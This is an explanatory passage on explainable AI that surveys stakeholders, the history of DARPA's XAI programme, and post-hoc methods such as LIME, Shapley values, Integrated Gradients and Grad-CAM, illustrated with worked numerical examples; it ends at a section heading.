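# Explainable AI: post-hoc methods, visualisation and causal inference

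## What explainable AI is and how its methods are sorted

Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that tries to make the behaviour of machine-learning models understandable to people. A machine-learning model is a rule, learned by a computer from data, for turning inputs into predictions. Each input variable, such as a person's income or one pixel of a photograph, is called a feature. Many models are black boxes, meaning that people cannot follow their computation, either because the owner keeps it hidden or because it is too complex. Most XAI methods take a trained model and produce an account of it, such as a list of scores, a plot, a heatmap or a statement of what would have changed the result.

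It does not take much complexity to lose a reader. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, start from a model that predicts the rent of an apartment from its area x₁ and its number of bedrooms x₂:

y = 2.1x₁ + 0.6x₂ + 500

In the first model, anyone can see that the rent rises with the area. A second model puts two intermediate quantities between the inputs and the output, z₁ = 0.4x₁ + 0.8x₂ − 232 and z₂ = 1.4x₁ + 2.8x₂ − 500, and predicts the rent as 0.2z₁ − 0.4z₂ − 125. The arithmetic is still simple, but few people will notice that larger apartments are now cheaper. Multiplied out, the formula is −0.48x₁ − 0.96x₂ + 28.6, so the rent falls as the area rises. A deep neural network may have millions of intermediate quantities, with non-linear functions between the layers, so nobody can multiply it out into one short formula.

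### Who wants an explanation

Suppose a bank uses a black-box model to decide on loans. The developer asks whether the model relies on something irrelevant, and where it will fail. A loan officer looking at one recommendation asks whether to follow it. A rejected applicant asks why, and what would have to change to get the loan. An auditor asks how the model treats thousands of applicants, and whether some groups do worse than others for no good reason.

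*"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (2022) points out that these people also differ in what they know. Engineers can use a technical account of the model. Subject-matter experts may have no use for one, and want an explanation in the terms of their own field. People affected by a decision may know neither the technology nor the field. Auditors and regulators understand how data and algorithms interact, and compare cases to look for systemic problems. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) derives similar groups from legal requirements but defines two of them more broadly. Its operators include both people who must approve every output and people who only monitor a system and can stop it. Its affected persons include businesses and the organisations that represent workers or consumers.

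The purposes of explanations can also conflict. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) lists five: winning acceptance for a system, justifying single decisions, exposing faulty reasoning in time to correct it, improving the model, and helping everyone involved to learn. A company that wants acceptance will like an explanation that reassures its customers, but someone looking for errors needs one that is true even when it is embarrassing. Researchers call this quality faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes, whether or not people find it convincing.

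In practice, developers have benefited most from explainable AI. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) observed that developers, theorists and ethicists write the great majority of the literature, and that people who only use AI systems generally do not contribute to it. An interview study, *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), found that explanations of single predictions went overwhelmingly to engineers and data scientists, who used them to check models before release, and seldom to end users. That study is seven years old and covers only organisations that agreed to talk, but *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) similarly complained that researchers often developed their algorithms with no particular use in mind, or mainly for other developers. It recommends starting with the questions people ask, such as why the system did not make a different prediction, how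 to change a case so that it would, and how well the system performs.

### From rule traces to DARPA's programme

The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s were easy to explain because they applied if–then rules that people had written by hand. MYCIN, a research prototype for diagnosing bloodstream infections, could list the rules that had contributed to a diagnosis. In the 1980s, truth maintenance systems recorded each inference so that a program could trace a conclusion back to its assumptions. Such explanations were almost guaranteed to be faithful, because they showed the rules that had produced the answer.

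Models that learn from data have no such rules to show. By 1993 Towell and Shavlik were extracting rules from trained neural networks, an early case included in Karimi's survey of the field in *Position* (2026). Karimi dates two of the best-known methods, LIME and Grad-CAM, to 2016. LIME, by Ribeiro and colleagues, explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model to the black box's behaviour near that case. Grad-CAM, by Selvaraju and colleagues, draws a heatmap over an image to mark the regions that mattered for a network's output. The European Union adopted its data protection regulation in the same year, and many companies took it to require explanations of automated decisions.

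Also in 2016, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, invited bids for a programme called XAI. According to the programme's public page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the researchers were to build models that are easier to explain without losing predictive accuracy, and to enable people to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" the systems. Because the goal is appropriate trust, a user who learns to distrust a system where it is weak counts as a success.

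At the meeting for bidders, Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, named as the target an end user who depends on a system's decisions or recommendations. That user wants to know why the system did something and why it did not do something else, when it succeeds and fails, when to trust it, and how to correct its errors. Gunning proposed three technical strategies:

- deep explanation, which modifies deep learning so that networks learn features people can explain;
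- interpretable models, which have more structure, including causal structure, from the start;
- model induction, which infers an explainable model from any black box.

Only model induction is strictly post hoc, so the plan left considerable room for models that need less explaining. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, think the programme had nearly the opposite effect, bringing post-hoc methods into the mainstream and leaving inherently interpretable designs "somewhat of an afterthought". Gunning also included a chart in his slides that plotted existing techniques by accuracy and explainability. He labelled the explainability axis "notional", so the trade-off it shows is a judgement rather than a measurement.

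By the following year eleven teams were at work, according to Gunning (2017) in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. A twelfth group studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory served as evaluator. The test problems came from two kinds of military work. In one, an analyst uses a classifier to sift large collections of video and other media; in the other, an operator decides which missions to give an autonomous vehicle. One team, led by the contractor Raytheon BBN, included Grad-CAM among its techniques. The evaluation plan covered users' satisfaction with the explanations, their mental model (their understanding of how the system behaves), their task performance and the appropriateness of their trust, with extra credit if they could find and correct errors. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program*, describe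 the teams' evaluations as tests of user understanding, trust and task performance.

The programme was scheduled to run until 2021 and end with the delivery of a software library. The resulting public toolkit, XAITK, combines a searchable collection of open-source contributions with a common software framework. The research results are harder to summarise. The account by Druce and colleagues, from Charles River Analytics, the University of Massachusetts and Brown University, is useful because it includes failures.

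Their first subject was an agent that had learned to play Amidar, an old Atari game in which the player moves around a board and paints it while avoiding enemies. The agent played about as well as a person and appeared to dodge enemies at the last moment. The team wanted explanations of the form "it went west to avoid the enemy, and without the enemy it would have gone straight on", but however they tried, the explanations made no sense. So they tested the agent by removing enemies, painting parts of the board in advance and moving the player elsewhere. Its score collapsed in every case. The agent had memorised good moves for the situations it usually met and had learned no general rule, so the only explanation for a move was that the agent had learned it. A plausible story about dodging enemies would have badly misled anyone who had watched only normal play.

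The team's final study had a better result. People played a small custom version of the strategy game StarCraft II and could choose when to leave part of the work to an AI helper. Druce and colleagues report that, with explanations, participants formed better mental models of the helper and scored better together with it. They found no evidence of significant improvement without explanations. This is encouraging, but the team built the explanation system it tested, the study covers only one game, and the full figures are left to another publication. Participants also arrived with firm and wrong ideas about how game AI works, which were hard to correct with explanations.

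### Words without agreed definitions

The field still has no settled definitions of "explainability" and "interpretability". Many researchers use the terms interchangeably, and others distinguish them in conflicting ways. Afroogh and colleagues, for example, reserve "interpretable" for models that developers and subject experts can understand directly. They use "explainable AI" for attempts to account for a black box through a second, approximate model or through estimates of how much each variable matters. They add that the second model must differ from the first in some meaningful way, since otherwise the first would not have been a black box.

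Building this last step into the definition implies that every post-hoc explanation is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness, which settles much of the dispute over such methods before anyone has tested them. This report therefore uses more neutral terms. "Explainable AI" means the whole field, and "explanation" means any account of a model's behaviour intended for people. Whether an explanation is faithful is a question to investigate case by case. "Interpretable" appears only in the phrase "inherently interpretable model", which means a model simple or structured enough for a person to read directly.

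### The standard distinctions

Short rule lists and linear formulas with a few terms are inherently interpretable, because people can read the computation itself. Size matters as much as type, since nobody can read a decision tree with ten thousand branches. Post-hoc methods explain a model after training, without changing it. Their explanations are separate from the model and can be wrong about it, so some critics oppose using them in high-stakes decisions.

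Explanations also differ in how much they cover. A local explanation covers one prediction, such as the refusal of a loan, while a global explanation covers the model's overall behaviour. The refused applicant has little use for a global explanation, and an auditor would learn little from a single local one, because a feature that decided one case may be irrelevant in the next.

Methods also differ in how much access to the model they need. A model-agnostic method needs only the model's inputs and outputs. *Causal Dependence Plots* (Loftus, Bynum and Hansen, 2023) describes the usual procedure, in which the researcher varies one feature along a grid of values, holds the others at values from a dataset, and records the predictions. This works on any model, including one that a company lets outsiders query but not inspect, but it can only show how outputs respond to inputs. Model-specific methods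 use internal information, such as the activations of a network's units or its gradients (the rates at which the output changes as some quantity in the network changes). They can show more, but a method that relies on the layers of a neural network can't be applied to a model without layers.

The distinctions cut across one another. LIME is post hoc, local and model-agnostic; Grad-CAM is post hoc and local too, but model-specific.

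### The families of methods

Sorted by what they give the reader, the main families are these:

- A surrogate model is a simple model, such as a small decision tree, that a researcher fits to imitate the complex one, either everywhere or near one case.
- A feature attribution is a score for each feature that states its share in a prediction, as in LIME and in SHAP, a method based on the Shapley value from game theory.
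- Response plots show how predictions change as one or two features vary, and the best known is the partial dependence plot, a curve of the average prediction as one feature varies and the others keep their observed values.
- Images of what networks respond to include saliency maps, which are heatmaps of the parts of an input behind a prediction, and synthetic pictures that strongly activate some part of a network.
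- Counterfactual explanations describe a change to the input, usually the smallest one, that would have led to a different decision.
- Concept methods measure how much an idea with a human name, such as "striped", matters to a prediction.
- Work on internal components, often under the name mechanistic interpretability, tries to establish what the neurons and layers of a network do and how they jointly produce its output.

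The families overlap. LIME appears under both surrogates and attributions, because the scores it reports are the coefficients of a small surrogate model.

Karimi prefers to sort by question. "What?" questions concern the data, "how?" questions concern the model, and "why (not)?" questions concern one decision. This helps match a method to the person asking, and he argues that all of these questions are causal. The categories overlap, however. He puts LIME and SHAP under "how?", although each can answer his sample question of why a model made a specific decision for a given input. His "what?" group contains techniques such as clustering, which are useful preparation but do not explain a model, because they describe a dataset and would give the same result whatever model was later trained on it.

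### A worked example: schools and salaries

An explanation of a black box is hard to judge because, by assumption, nobody knows the right answer. A model small enough to check by hand avoids this problem. Loftus and colleagues use one about parental income, school funding and the starting salaries of a school's graduates. In their version, income is spread evenly between 0 and 1.5, random noise affects both funding and salaries, and they train models to predict salary from income and funding. The version here has only two income levels and no noise, and it uses their salary equation as the model instead of training one.

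Parental income P is 0.5 or 1, equally often. School funding depends on it: F = 2P³, which gives 0.25 or 2. The model receives both features and predicts the salary as

f = F − P²

The units are arbitrary, so a negative prediction is not a problem. A real user of a black box would not have the formula, which is shown here only so that readers can compare each explanation with what the model does.

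| Parental income P | School funding F | Prediction f | How often it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | half of all cases |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | half of all cases |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.75 | never |
| 1 | 0.25 | −0.75 | never |

The last two rows describe families that do not exist in this small world, but the formula still gives a number for each, and a model-agnostic method may well use that number.

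Whether a higher parental income raises the predicted salary depends on whether funding changes too. Starting from the first row, raising P to 1 while holding funding at 0.25 lowers the prediction from 0 to −0.75. If funding rises with income, as it does in this world, the prediction rises from 0 to 1. Both calculations are correct. The equation F = 2P³ describes how the world produces funding. Together with the incomes, it forms a small structural causal model, a set of equations for how each variable arises from its causes. The model f does not include this equation, so f alone cannot show which of the two changes a person asking about income has in mind.

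## Scores for each input: LIME, Shapley values and gradients

In the school example, the model predicts a salary of 1 for the family with P = 1 and F = 2. A feature attribution splits this prediction into one number for parental income and one for school funding. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to do this, and the best-known ones are based on three ideas. LIME uses a local surrogate. Shapley methods reveal the features one by one and average the resulting changes in the prediction. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's gradients along the way from a reference input to the actual one.

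### LIME: a simple model around one case

A model may be far too complicated to summarise as a whole and still behave almost like a linear formula near a single case. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is a procedure for finding that formula. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, begin by dividing the case into pieces that a person can recognise. For a text the pieces are its words. For a photograph they are superpixels, patches of similar neighbouring pixels. The model itself may work with something quite different, such as long lists of numbers that stand for words. The rest goes as follows:

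1. Make altered copies of the case by switching off random pieces, for example by deleting words or greying out patches.
2. Run the model on every copy and record its predictions.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
4. Fit a linear model to the weighted results, using no more than K pieces, and report its coefficients as the scores.

In symbols, let f be the black box, x the case, z an altered copy and z′ the list of ones and zeros that records which pieces the copy still has. LIME searches a class of simple models for the model g that minimises

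L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L = Σ πₓ(z) · [f(z) − g(z′)]²

The sum runs over the copies. The weight is πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and the width σ sets how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows. Ω penalises complexity, and Ribeiro and colleagues make it infinite for any formula with more than K pieces. To solve the problem approximately, they choose K pieces with the lasso (a regression that pushes most coefficients to zero), then fit the coefficients by least squares. In 2016, using 5,000 copies to explain one prediction of a forest of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of an image network took about ten minutes.

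In one of their examples, a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism was right on 94% of test posts. LIME's scores showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. On a new set of websites about the two subjects, the classifier was right only 57.3% of the time. The researchers trained a second version after removing many such words by hand. It did worse on the original test (88.6%) but better on the websites (69.0%). Choosing by test accuracy would have favoured the first version, but most people who compared the explanations chose the second, even though they had no training in machine learning.

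In another experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier on photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Of 27 graduate students, 10 trusted the classifier before seeing LIME's explanations and 3 afterwards, while the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. This example suits LIME because LIME scores patches of a picture, and snow fills a patch. But as Ribeiro and colleagues point out, no selection of patches will explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro".

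### How the neighbourhood changes the answer

LIME's coefficients depend on what counts as "near" the input. Suppose we fit a straight line to the school model f = F − P² around P = 1, varying income and funding independently and weighting all samples equally. If the sampled incomes are spread evenly from 0.9 to 1.1, the coefficient of P is −2. If they are spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, it is −1.5, and from 0 to 1, it is −1. Each line is the best fit for its range, so the correct coefficient depends on the range chosen.

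Sampling only families that exist would not help. Income and funding always rise together in this small world, so the formula 2P − 1, which gives all the credit to income, and the formula (F − 0.25)/1.75, which gives it all to funding, both match the model perfectly on the two real families. LIME can separate the two features only by querying the model about families that never occur.

For tabular data, LIME cuts each feature into bins, four by default, and records only whether a sample falls in the same bin as the original case. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analyses the effect of this when the black box is itself linear. On average, each coefficient is proportional to the model's gradient, so LIME does pick out features that matter. But LIME can fail if the width is poorly chosen. A very large width makes the surrogate summarise the whole model, while a very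 small one puts nearly all the weight on samples that share every bin with the original, so the fit is a constant that contains no information about any feature. In the paper's setting, an unlucky width could even make an important feature's score vanish.

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) qualifies the last result, which depended on a simplification in how the earlier analysis treated the bins. In the newer analysis, the size of the scores depended on the number of bins but not on the width. For one linear model with ten features, going from four bins to five sent every score close to zero. This can happen when a value lies in the middle bin of the five and the data are symmetric, because samples inside the bin then have the same average as samples outside it. A linear model gives the same average prediction for both groups, so LIME gives the feature a score of zero however strongly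 the model depends on it.

Users can check how well the surrogate fits the copies, as Ribeiro and colleagues recommend, but the check is weaker if the surrogate was fitted to those same copies. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, knew of no LIME implementation that held some copies back for testing, although holding data back is normal practice elsewhere in machine learning.

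### Shapley values: averaging over every order

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the proceeds of a joint project among the people who took part. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used it as the basis of SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), with features as the participants and the prediction as the proceeds. Before anything is known about a case, the best guess is the model's mean prediction. Now reveal the features one at a time, and credit each with the change it makes. The changes can depend on the order, so the Shapley value of a feature is its average change over all orders:

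φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

M is the number of features, and the sum runs over all sets S of features that leave out feature i. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

The symbol v stands for the value function, the rule for what the model predicts when only some features are known. It is necessary because most models can't make a prediction with inputs missing. The usual rule is to keep the known features as they are, fill in the others with values drawn from their overall distribution, and average the predictions. For the family with P = 1 and F = 2, this gives:

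| What is known | Predictions averaged | Value |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 and 1 | 0.5 |
| P = 1 | −0.75 and 1 | 0.125 |
| F = 2 | 1.75 and 1 | 1.375 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

If income comes first, it lowers the prediction by 0.375, from 0.5 to 0.125, and funding then adds 0.875 to reach 1. If funding comes first, it adds 0.875 to reach 1.375, and income then lowers the prediction by 0.375. Each feature contributes the same amount in both orders because the features do not interact in this model. So P's score is −0.375 and F's is +0.875. They sum to 0.5, the amount by which this family's prediction exceeds the mean.

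The predictions −0.75 and 1.75 are for the two kinds of family that never occur. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with a conditional value function, which uses the known features to guess the missing ones, but they then allow features to be assumed independent to make SHAP easier to compute. That assumption is false in the school example, and conditional or causal value functions would give different scores.

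For a linear model with independent features the whole calculation shrinks to a product, the feature's coefficient times its distance from its mean. In the rent formula y = 2.1x₁ + 0.6x₂ + 500, an apartment whose area is 10 units above average gets a score of 21 for area. (Lundberg and Lee print the formula's constant, here 500, as the starting point. For the scores to add up to the prediction, the starting point has to be the mean prediction.)

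### Three properties and one loophole

Lundberg and Lee's case for Shapley values rests on three properties:

- Local accuracy: the scores and the starting value add up to the prediction.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the case gets a score of zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature contributes more, or at least no less, whatever the other features are, the feature's score does not fall.

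Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) show in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* that some popular methods lacked consistency. In their example, one model predicts a disease risk of 80 for a patient with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else. A second model adds 10 for anyone with a cough, so cough matters more in that model. An older method, by Saabas, credits features only in the order they appear in the decision tree. If all four combinations of symptoms are equally common, cough's score under this method for a patient with both symptoms falls from 40 in the first model to 25 in the second, because the second tree tests for cough earlier. Cough's Shapley value rises from 30 to 35.

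Lundberg and colleagues also showed the first model to 34 people recruited online and asked them to divide the credit. The most common answer was an equal split, which matches the Shapley values. This is modest support for Shapley values, since the two symptoms play identical roles in the model and most fair rules would divide the credit equally between them.

Lundberg and Lee prove that, for any given value function v, the Shapley formula is the only additive attribution with all three properties. The theorem determines how to divide the credit once v is fixed, but the scores also depend on what v takes the model to predict for a family whose school funding is unknown, which the theorem doesn't determine.

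### Why the calculation is slow, and fast for trees

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the value of every subset of features, and M features have 2ᴹ subsets. With 30 features there are more than a billion subsets, and each may require averaging over many filled-in cases.

Lundberg and Lee's general remedy is Kernel SHAP, which samples subsets and fits a linear model to the results, much as LIME does, but with different weights. A subset of size s gets the weight (M − 1) / [C(M, s) · s · (M − s)], where M is the number of features and C(M, s) is the number of subsets of that size. With four features, the weight is 0.25 for subsets of one or three and 0.125 for subsets of two. A copy with nearly everything switched off therefore counts as much as one with nearly everything left on, whereas LIME gives more weight to copies close to the original. With Kernel SHAP's weights and no complexity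 penalty, a regression over all the subsets returns the exact Shapley values, and a regression over a sample of them gives an estimate.

Decision trees allow a much better shortcut. A tree of depth D tests at most D features on the way to any one leaf, so most subsets differ only in features that are irrelevant to that leaf. TreeSHAP, developed by Lundberg and colleagues, goes down the tree once and tracks what proportion of the subsets of each size would reach each leaf, without listing the subsets. For an ensemble, it adds the scores from the separate trees, which is valid because the Shapley values of a sum of models are the sums of their Shapley values.

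For T trees with up to L leaves each, M features and maximum depth D, the computing time falls from the order of T·L·2ᴹ to T·L·D². With 100 features and trees of depth 10, this replaces a factor of about 10³⁰ with one of 100. Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction from 1,000 such trees in 0.08 seconds.

When a tree splits on a missing feature, TreeSHAP follows both branches and weights them by the share of training data that went each way. Its results can therefore differ from those of Kernel SHAP with independent features, even though both are called "SHAP values" of the same model. Later versions are even faster. GPUTreeShap spreads the work over a graphics processor, and FastTreeShap stores intermediate results. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) uses polynomial arithmetic to compute exact values in linear time without using more memory.

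Large neural networks do not have this structure. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels, going through the features in a single order already takes 10,000 runs of the model, and one order gives a poor estimate of the average over all of them. Language models have the same problem with long prompts if every word counts as a feature. One can group the words or pixels into larger pieces, which makes the scores coarser, or use the network's gradients.

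### Integrated Gradients: adding up the slope along a path

Software can compute a network's gradient for all the inputs at once, but the plain gradient, used as an attribution, can miss an input that matters. For example, a function might rise from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stay at 1. At x = 2 its gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, even though the output would be 0 if x were 0. LIME with a narrow neighbourhood has the same problem.

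Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoid it by choosing a reference input x′, the baseline, and collecting gradients along the straight line from there to the actual input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves from the baseline to x. In the plateau example, the gradient is 1 between 0 and 1, and 0 between 1 and 2. The average gradient is ½ and the distance is 2, so x gets the full credit of 1.

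In the school model, the baseline is the poorer family (0.5, 0.25) and the input is the richer family (1, 2). The gradient with respect to P is −2P, which goes from −1 to −2 along the line between them and averages −1.5. Multiplying this average by the income difference of 0.5 gives P a score of −0.75. The gradient with respect to F is always 1, and the difference in funding is 1.75, so F scores +1.75. The scores add up to 1, exactly the difference between the two predictions. This property, called completeness, holds for any function with well-behaved gradients.

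A program approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually came within 5% of the right total, though a translation system needed 100 to 1,000. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the difference in predictions, so if they do not, the program should use more points.

They also require that two networks that compute the same function get the same scores, even if their architectures differ. Integrated Gradients meets this condition because gradients depend only on the function. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation don't, because they pass the prediction backwards through the network using their own rules. The original paper also argued that Integrated Gradients is the only path-based method that treats interchangeable features alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations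 of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that other researchers have since found counterexamples to its uniqueness claims. They offer four new sets of axioms, each of which only Integrated Gradients satisfies within a certain class of attribution methods.

The method also helped Sundararajan and colleagues find a flaw in a network that predicts the activity of molecules. They noticed that several atoms had identical scores despite having different neighbours. The cause was the network's architecture, which kept information about atoms from mixing properly with information about pairs of atoms. This is good evidence that the method is useful, because the developers could confirm the flaw without relying on the scores.

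### The choice of baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and has a prediction near zero, such as a black image, or a text in which every word's numerical code is zero. However, the formula multiplies each gradient by the difference between the input and the baseline, so with a black baseline, a black pixel in the photograph scores zero, however the network uses it. They mention that an image of random noise would also lack signal, but prefer black partly because the resulting visualisations may be cleaner.

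The meaning of "no signal" is even less clear for tables. With a baseline of zero income and zero funding, the scores for the richer family are −1 and +2. With a baseline of average income (0.75) and average funding (1.125), they are −0.4375 and +0.875.

Another option is to draw many baselines from the data and average the scores. In the school example, half of the baselines would be the poorer family, with scores of −0.75 and +1.75, and the other half would be the richer family itself, with scores of zero. The averages are −0.375 and +0.875, the same as the Shapley values above. So in this model, the two methods differ only in which families they use for comparison.

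### Different questions, different scores

| Comparison for the family with P = 1, F = 2 | P | F | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient: a very small change in one feature | −2 per unit | +1 per unit | none |
| Shapley values: the mean prediction of 0.5 | −0.375 | +0.875 | 0.5 |
| Integrated Gradients: the poorer family | −0.75 | +1.75 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients: zero income and funding | −1 | +2 | 1 |

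Every row is correct. The Shapley values explain why this family's prediction is above average, and the third row explains why it differs from the poorer family's. The gradient shows how a slightly higher income would change the prediction if funding stayed the same. But a parent would be wrong to read any of these rows as "more income would lower my child's salary", because funding would rise with income.

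*FADO* (Flaxman, Carr and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which one feature affects the outcome only through a second feature. TreeSHAP assigns the first feature little importance, although changing that feature would have a large effect on the outcome.

Even with the same baseline, methods can disagree if features interact. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of two numbers, and move from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Integrated Gradients follows the straight line between these points, where x₁ is always smaller, so x₁ gets all the credit. Shapley's method switches the features from their old values to their new ones one at a time. The output stays at 0 until the second switch, so the feature switched last gets the credit, and averaging over both orders gives each feature ½. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat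 subjective".

Han and colleagues put these disagreements in a common framework by showing that LIME, Kernel SHAP, Integrated Gradients and five other methods all fit a linear model to the black box, but differ in the neighbourhood they cover and in how they measure error. They also prove a "no free lunch" theorem: unless the black box is as simple as the surrogate, an explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood will fit badly in some other. The best method therefore depends on the neighbourhood. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that anyone who publishes scores should state five choices behind them: the value function (which the label "SHAP values" alone does not specify), the reference input, the path, the way of perturbing the input, and the rule for passing credit back through a network.

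Even a correct score may also reveal little about other cases. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) considers a user who knows a model's prediction and gradient at one point. If the model could be a polynomial of any degree, the user can't infer anything about its decisions at any finite set of other points, because for every pattern of decisions there, some polynomial fits both that pattern and what the user knows. If the gradient is bounded and can change only gradually, the explanation narrows down what the model can do nearby. So if a loan applicant wants to infer from her scores how the bank would treat her with a slightly higher income, she needs some assurance that the model is smooth, which she usually lacks with a black box.

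## Heatmaps and synthetic images for vision networks

A small photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 50,000 pixels, too many for anyone to read their attribution scores as a list, so researchers draw the scores as a heatmap over the photograph. This heatmap, called a saliency map, shows where in that image the evidence for a prediction lies. For a photograph of a cat, it might highlight the ears. A feature visualisation is a synthetic image that a program generates from scratch, by searching for an image that strongly activates some unit of the network, so that people can see what the unit responds to. A feature visualisation of the "cat" output might contain a jumble of ears, eyes and fur that belongs to no particular cat.

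Most of this work concerns convolutional networks. These networks slide small filters across the image, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing how strongly the filter's pattern occurs at each position. Later layers apply filters to the feature maps of earlier ones, so they respond to larger and more complex patterns, such as parts of objects. The last layer turns the result into one score per class. A "unit" can be a single neuron or a whole feature map.

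### Plain gradients

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, approximate the score S for a class by a linear formula near one photograph I₀, as LIME later did, but take the weights directly from the gradient:

S(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

The gradient w has three entries for each pixel of a colour photograph, one each for red, green and blue. The saliency map uses the largest absolute value of the three. A small change to a bright pixel would therefore alter the class score a lot, in either direction. Computing the map takes a single backward pass through the network.

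Simonyan and colleagues expected the bright pixels in the heatmap to lie on the object, and they tested this in a 2013 competition for locating objects in photographs. They used the brightest 5% of pixels to sample the object's colours and the dimmest 30% to sample the background's. They then used a standard segmentation program to classify the remaining pixels, and drew a box around the resulting object. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which is respectable because they had trained their network only on class labels, without any boxes.

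However, the evidence for a prediction may lie outside the object. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a network that recognised wolves by the snow around them. A faithful map for that network should highlight the snow, which would count as a mistake in a localisation contest.

### Grad-CAM: weighting the feature maps

Some gradient-based maps hardly depend on the class in question. One popular variant, Guided Backpropagation, sets negative gradients to zero on the way back through the network, which gives crisp pictures. But for a photograph of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, found that its maps for "cat" and "dog" were nearly identical. Their own method works on the last convolutional layer, where the feature maps respond to complex patterns but still record where those patterns are:

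1. Run the photograph through the network and keep the feature maps A¹, A², … of the last convolutional layer.
2. Choose a class c and compute the gradient of its score yᶜ with respect to every cell of every feature map.
3. Average the gradients over the Z cells of each feature map to get its weight: αₖᶜ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂yᶜ/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ.
4. Add up the feature maps with these weights and set negative totals to zero: L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖᶜ Aᵏ).
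5. Stretch the result to the size of the photograph.

Suppose a layer has two feature maps. One responds to stripes and has the value 4 in the top left cell, and the other responds to floppy ears and has the value 3 in the bottom right cell. All other cells are zero. If the weights for "tiger cat" are 0.5 and −0.4, the totals are 2 in the top left and −1.2 in the bottom right, so only the top left lights up. If the weights for "boxer" are −0.2 and 0.6, the totals are −0.8 and 1.8, so only the bottom right lights up. The feature maps are the same in both cases, but the weights depend on the class.

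The grid has 14 by 14 cells in VGG-16 and AlexNet, the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used most. This is fine enough to locate a cat but too coarse to pick out its stripes. For more detail, they multiply the heatmap by the Guided Backpropagation map and call the product Guided Grad-CAM.

Two studies tested Guided Grad-CAM on people. In one, 43 online workers saw visualisations of photographs containing two kinds of object and identified which kind each visualisation was for. They were right 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44% with Guided Backpropagation, which is no better than chance. In the other, 54 workers compared explanations from VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet, using only cases where both networks were right. On a scale from −2 to 2, they rated VGG-16 more reliable by 1.27 points with Guided Grad-CAM and by 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation.

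To check faithfulness, Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of 2,510 images and measured how far the class score changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the heatmap was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, which is weak but higher than the 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation.

The most convincing evidence that the heatmaps are useful is a bug they helped to find. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on 250 images of each from a search engine. It did well on other images from the same source, but its accuracy on the test set was only 82%. The heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the network was misclassifying female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. In the training data, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of images per class the same,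 accuracy rose to 90% on a more balanced test set. The heatmaps showed only which parts of the image mattered to the prediction, so the researchers identified gender as the cause from the pattern of errors and the make-up of the data, and confirmed it by retraining.

In another experiment, Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat imperceptibly, so that the network was more than 99.99% confident that it showed an airliner. The heatmaps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still fell on the right animals, which they take as a sign of robustness. But the network now gave both classes a probability of practically zero, so a heatmap that falls on the cat is no evidence that the network has classified anything as a cat.

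### Maps that survive the destruction of the network

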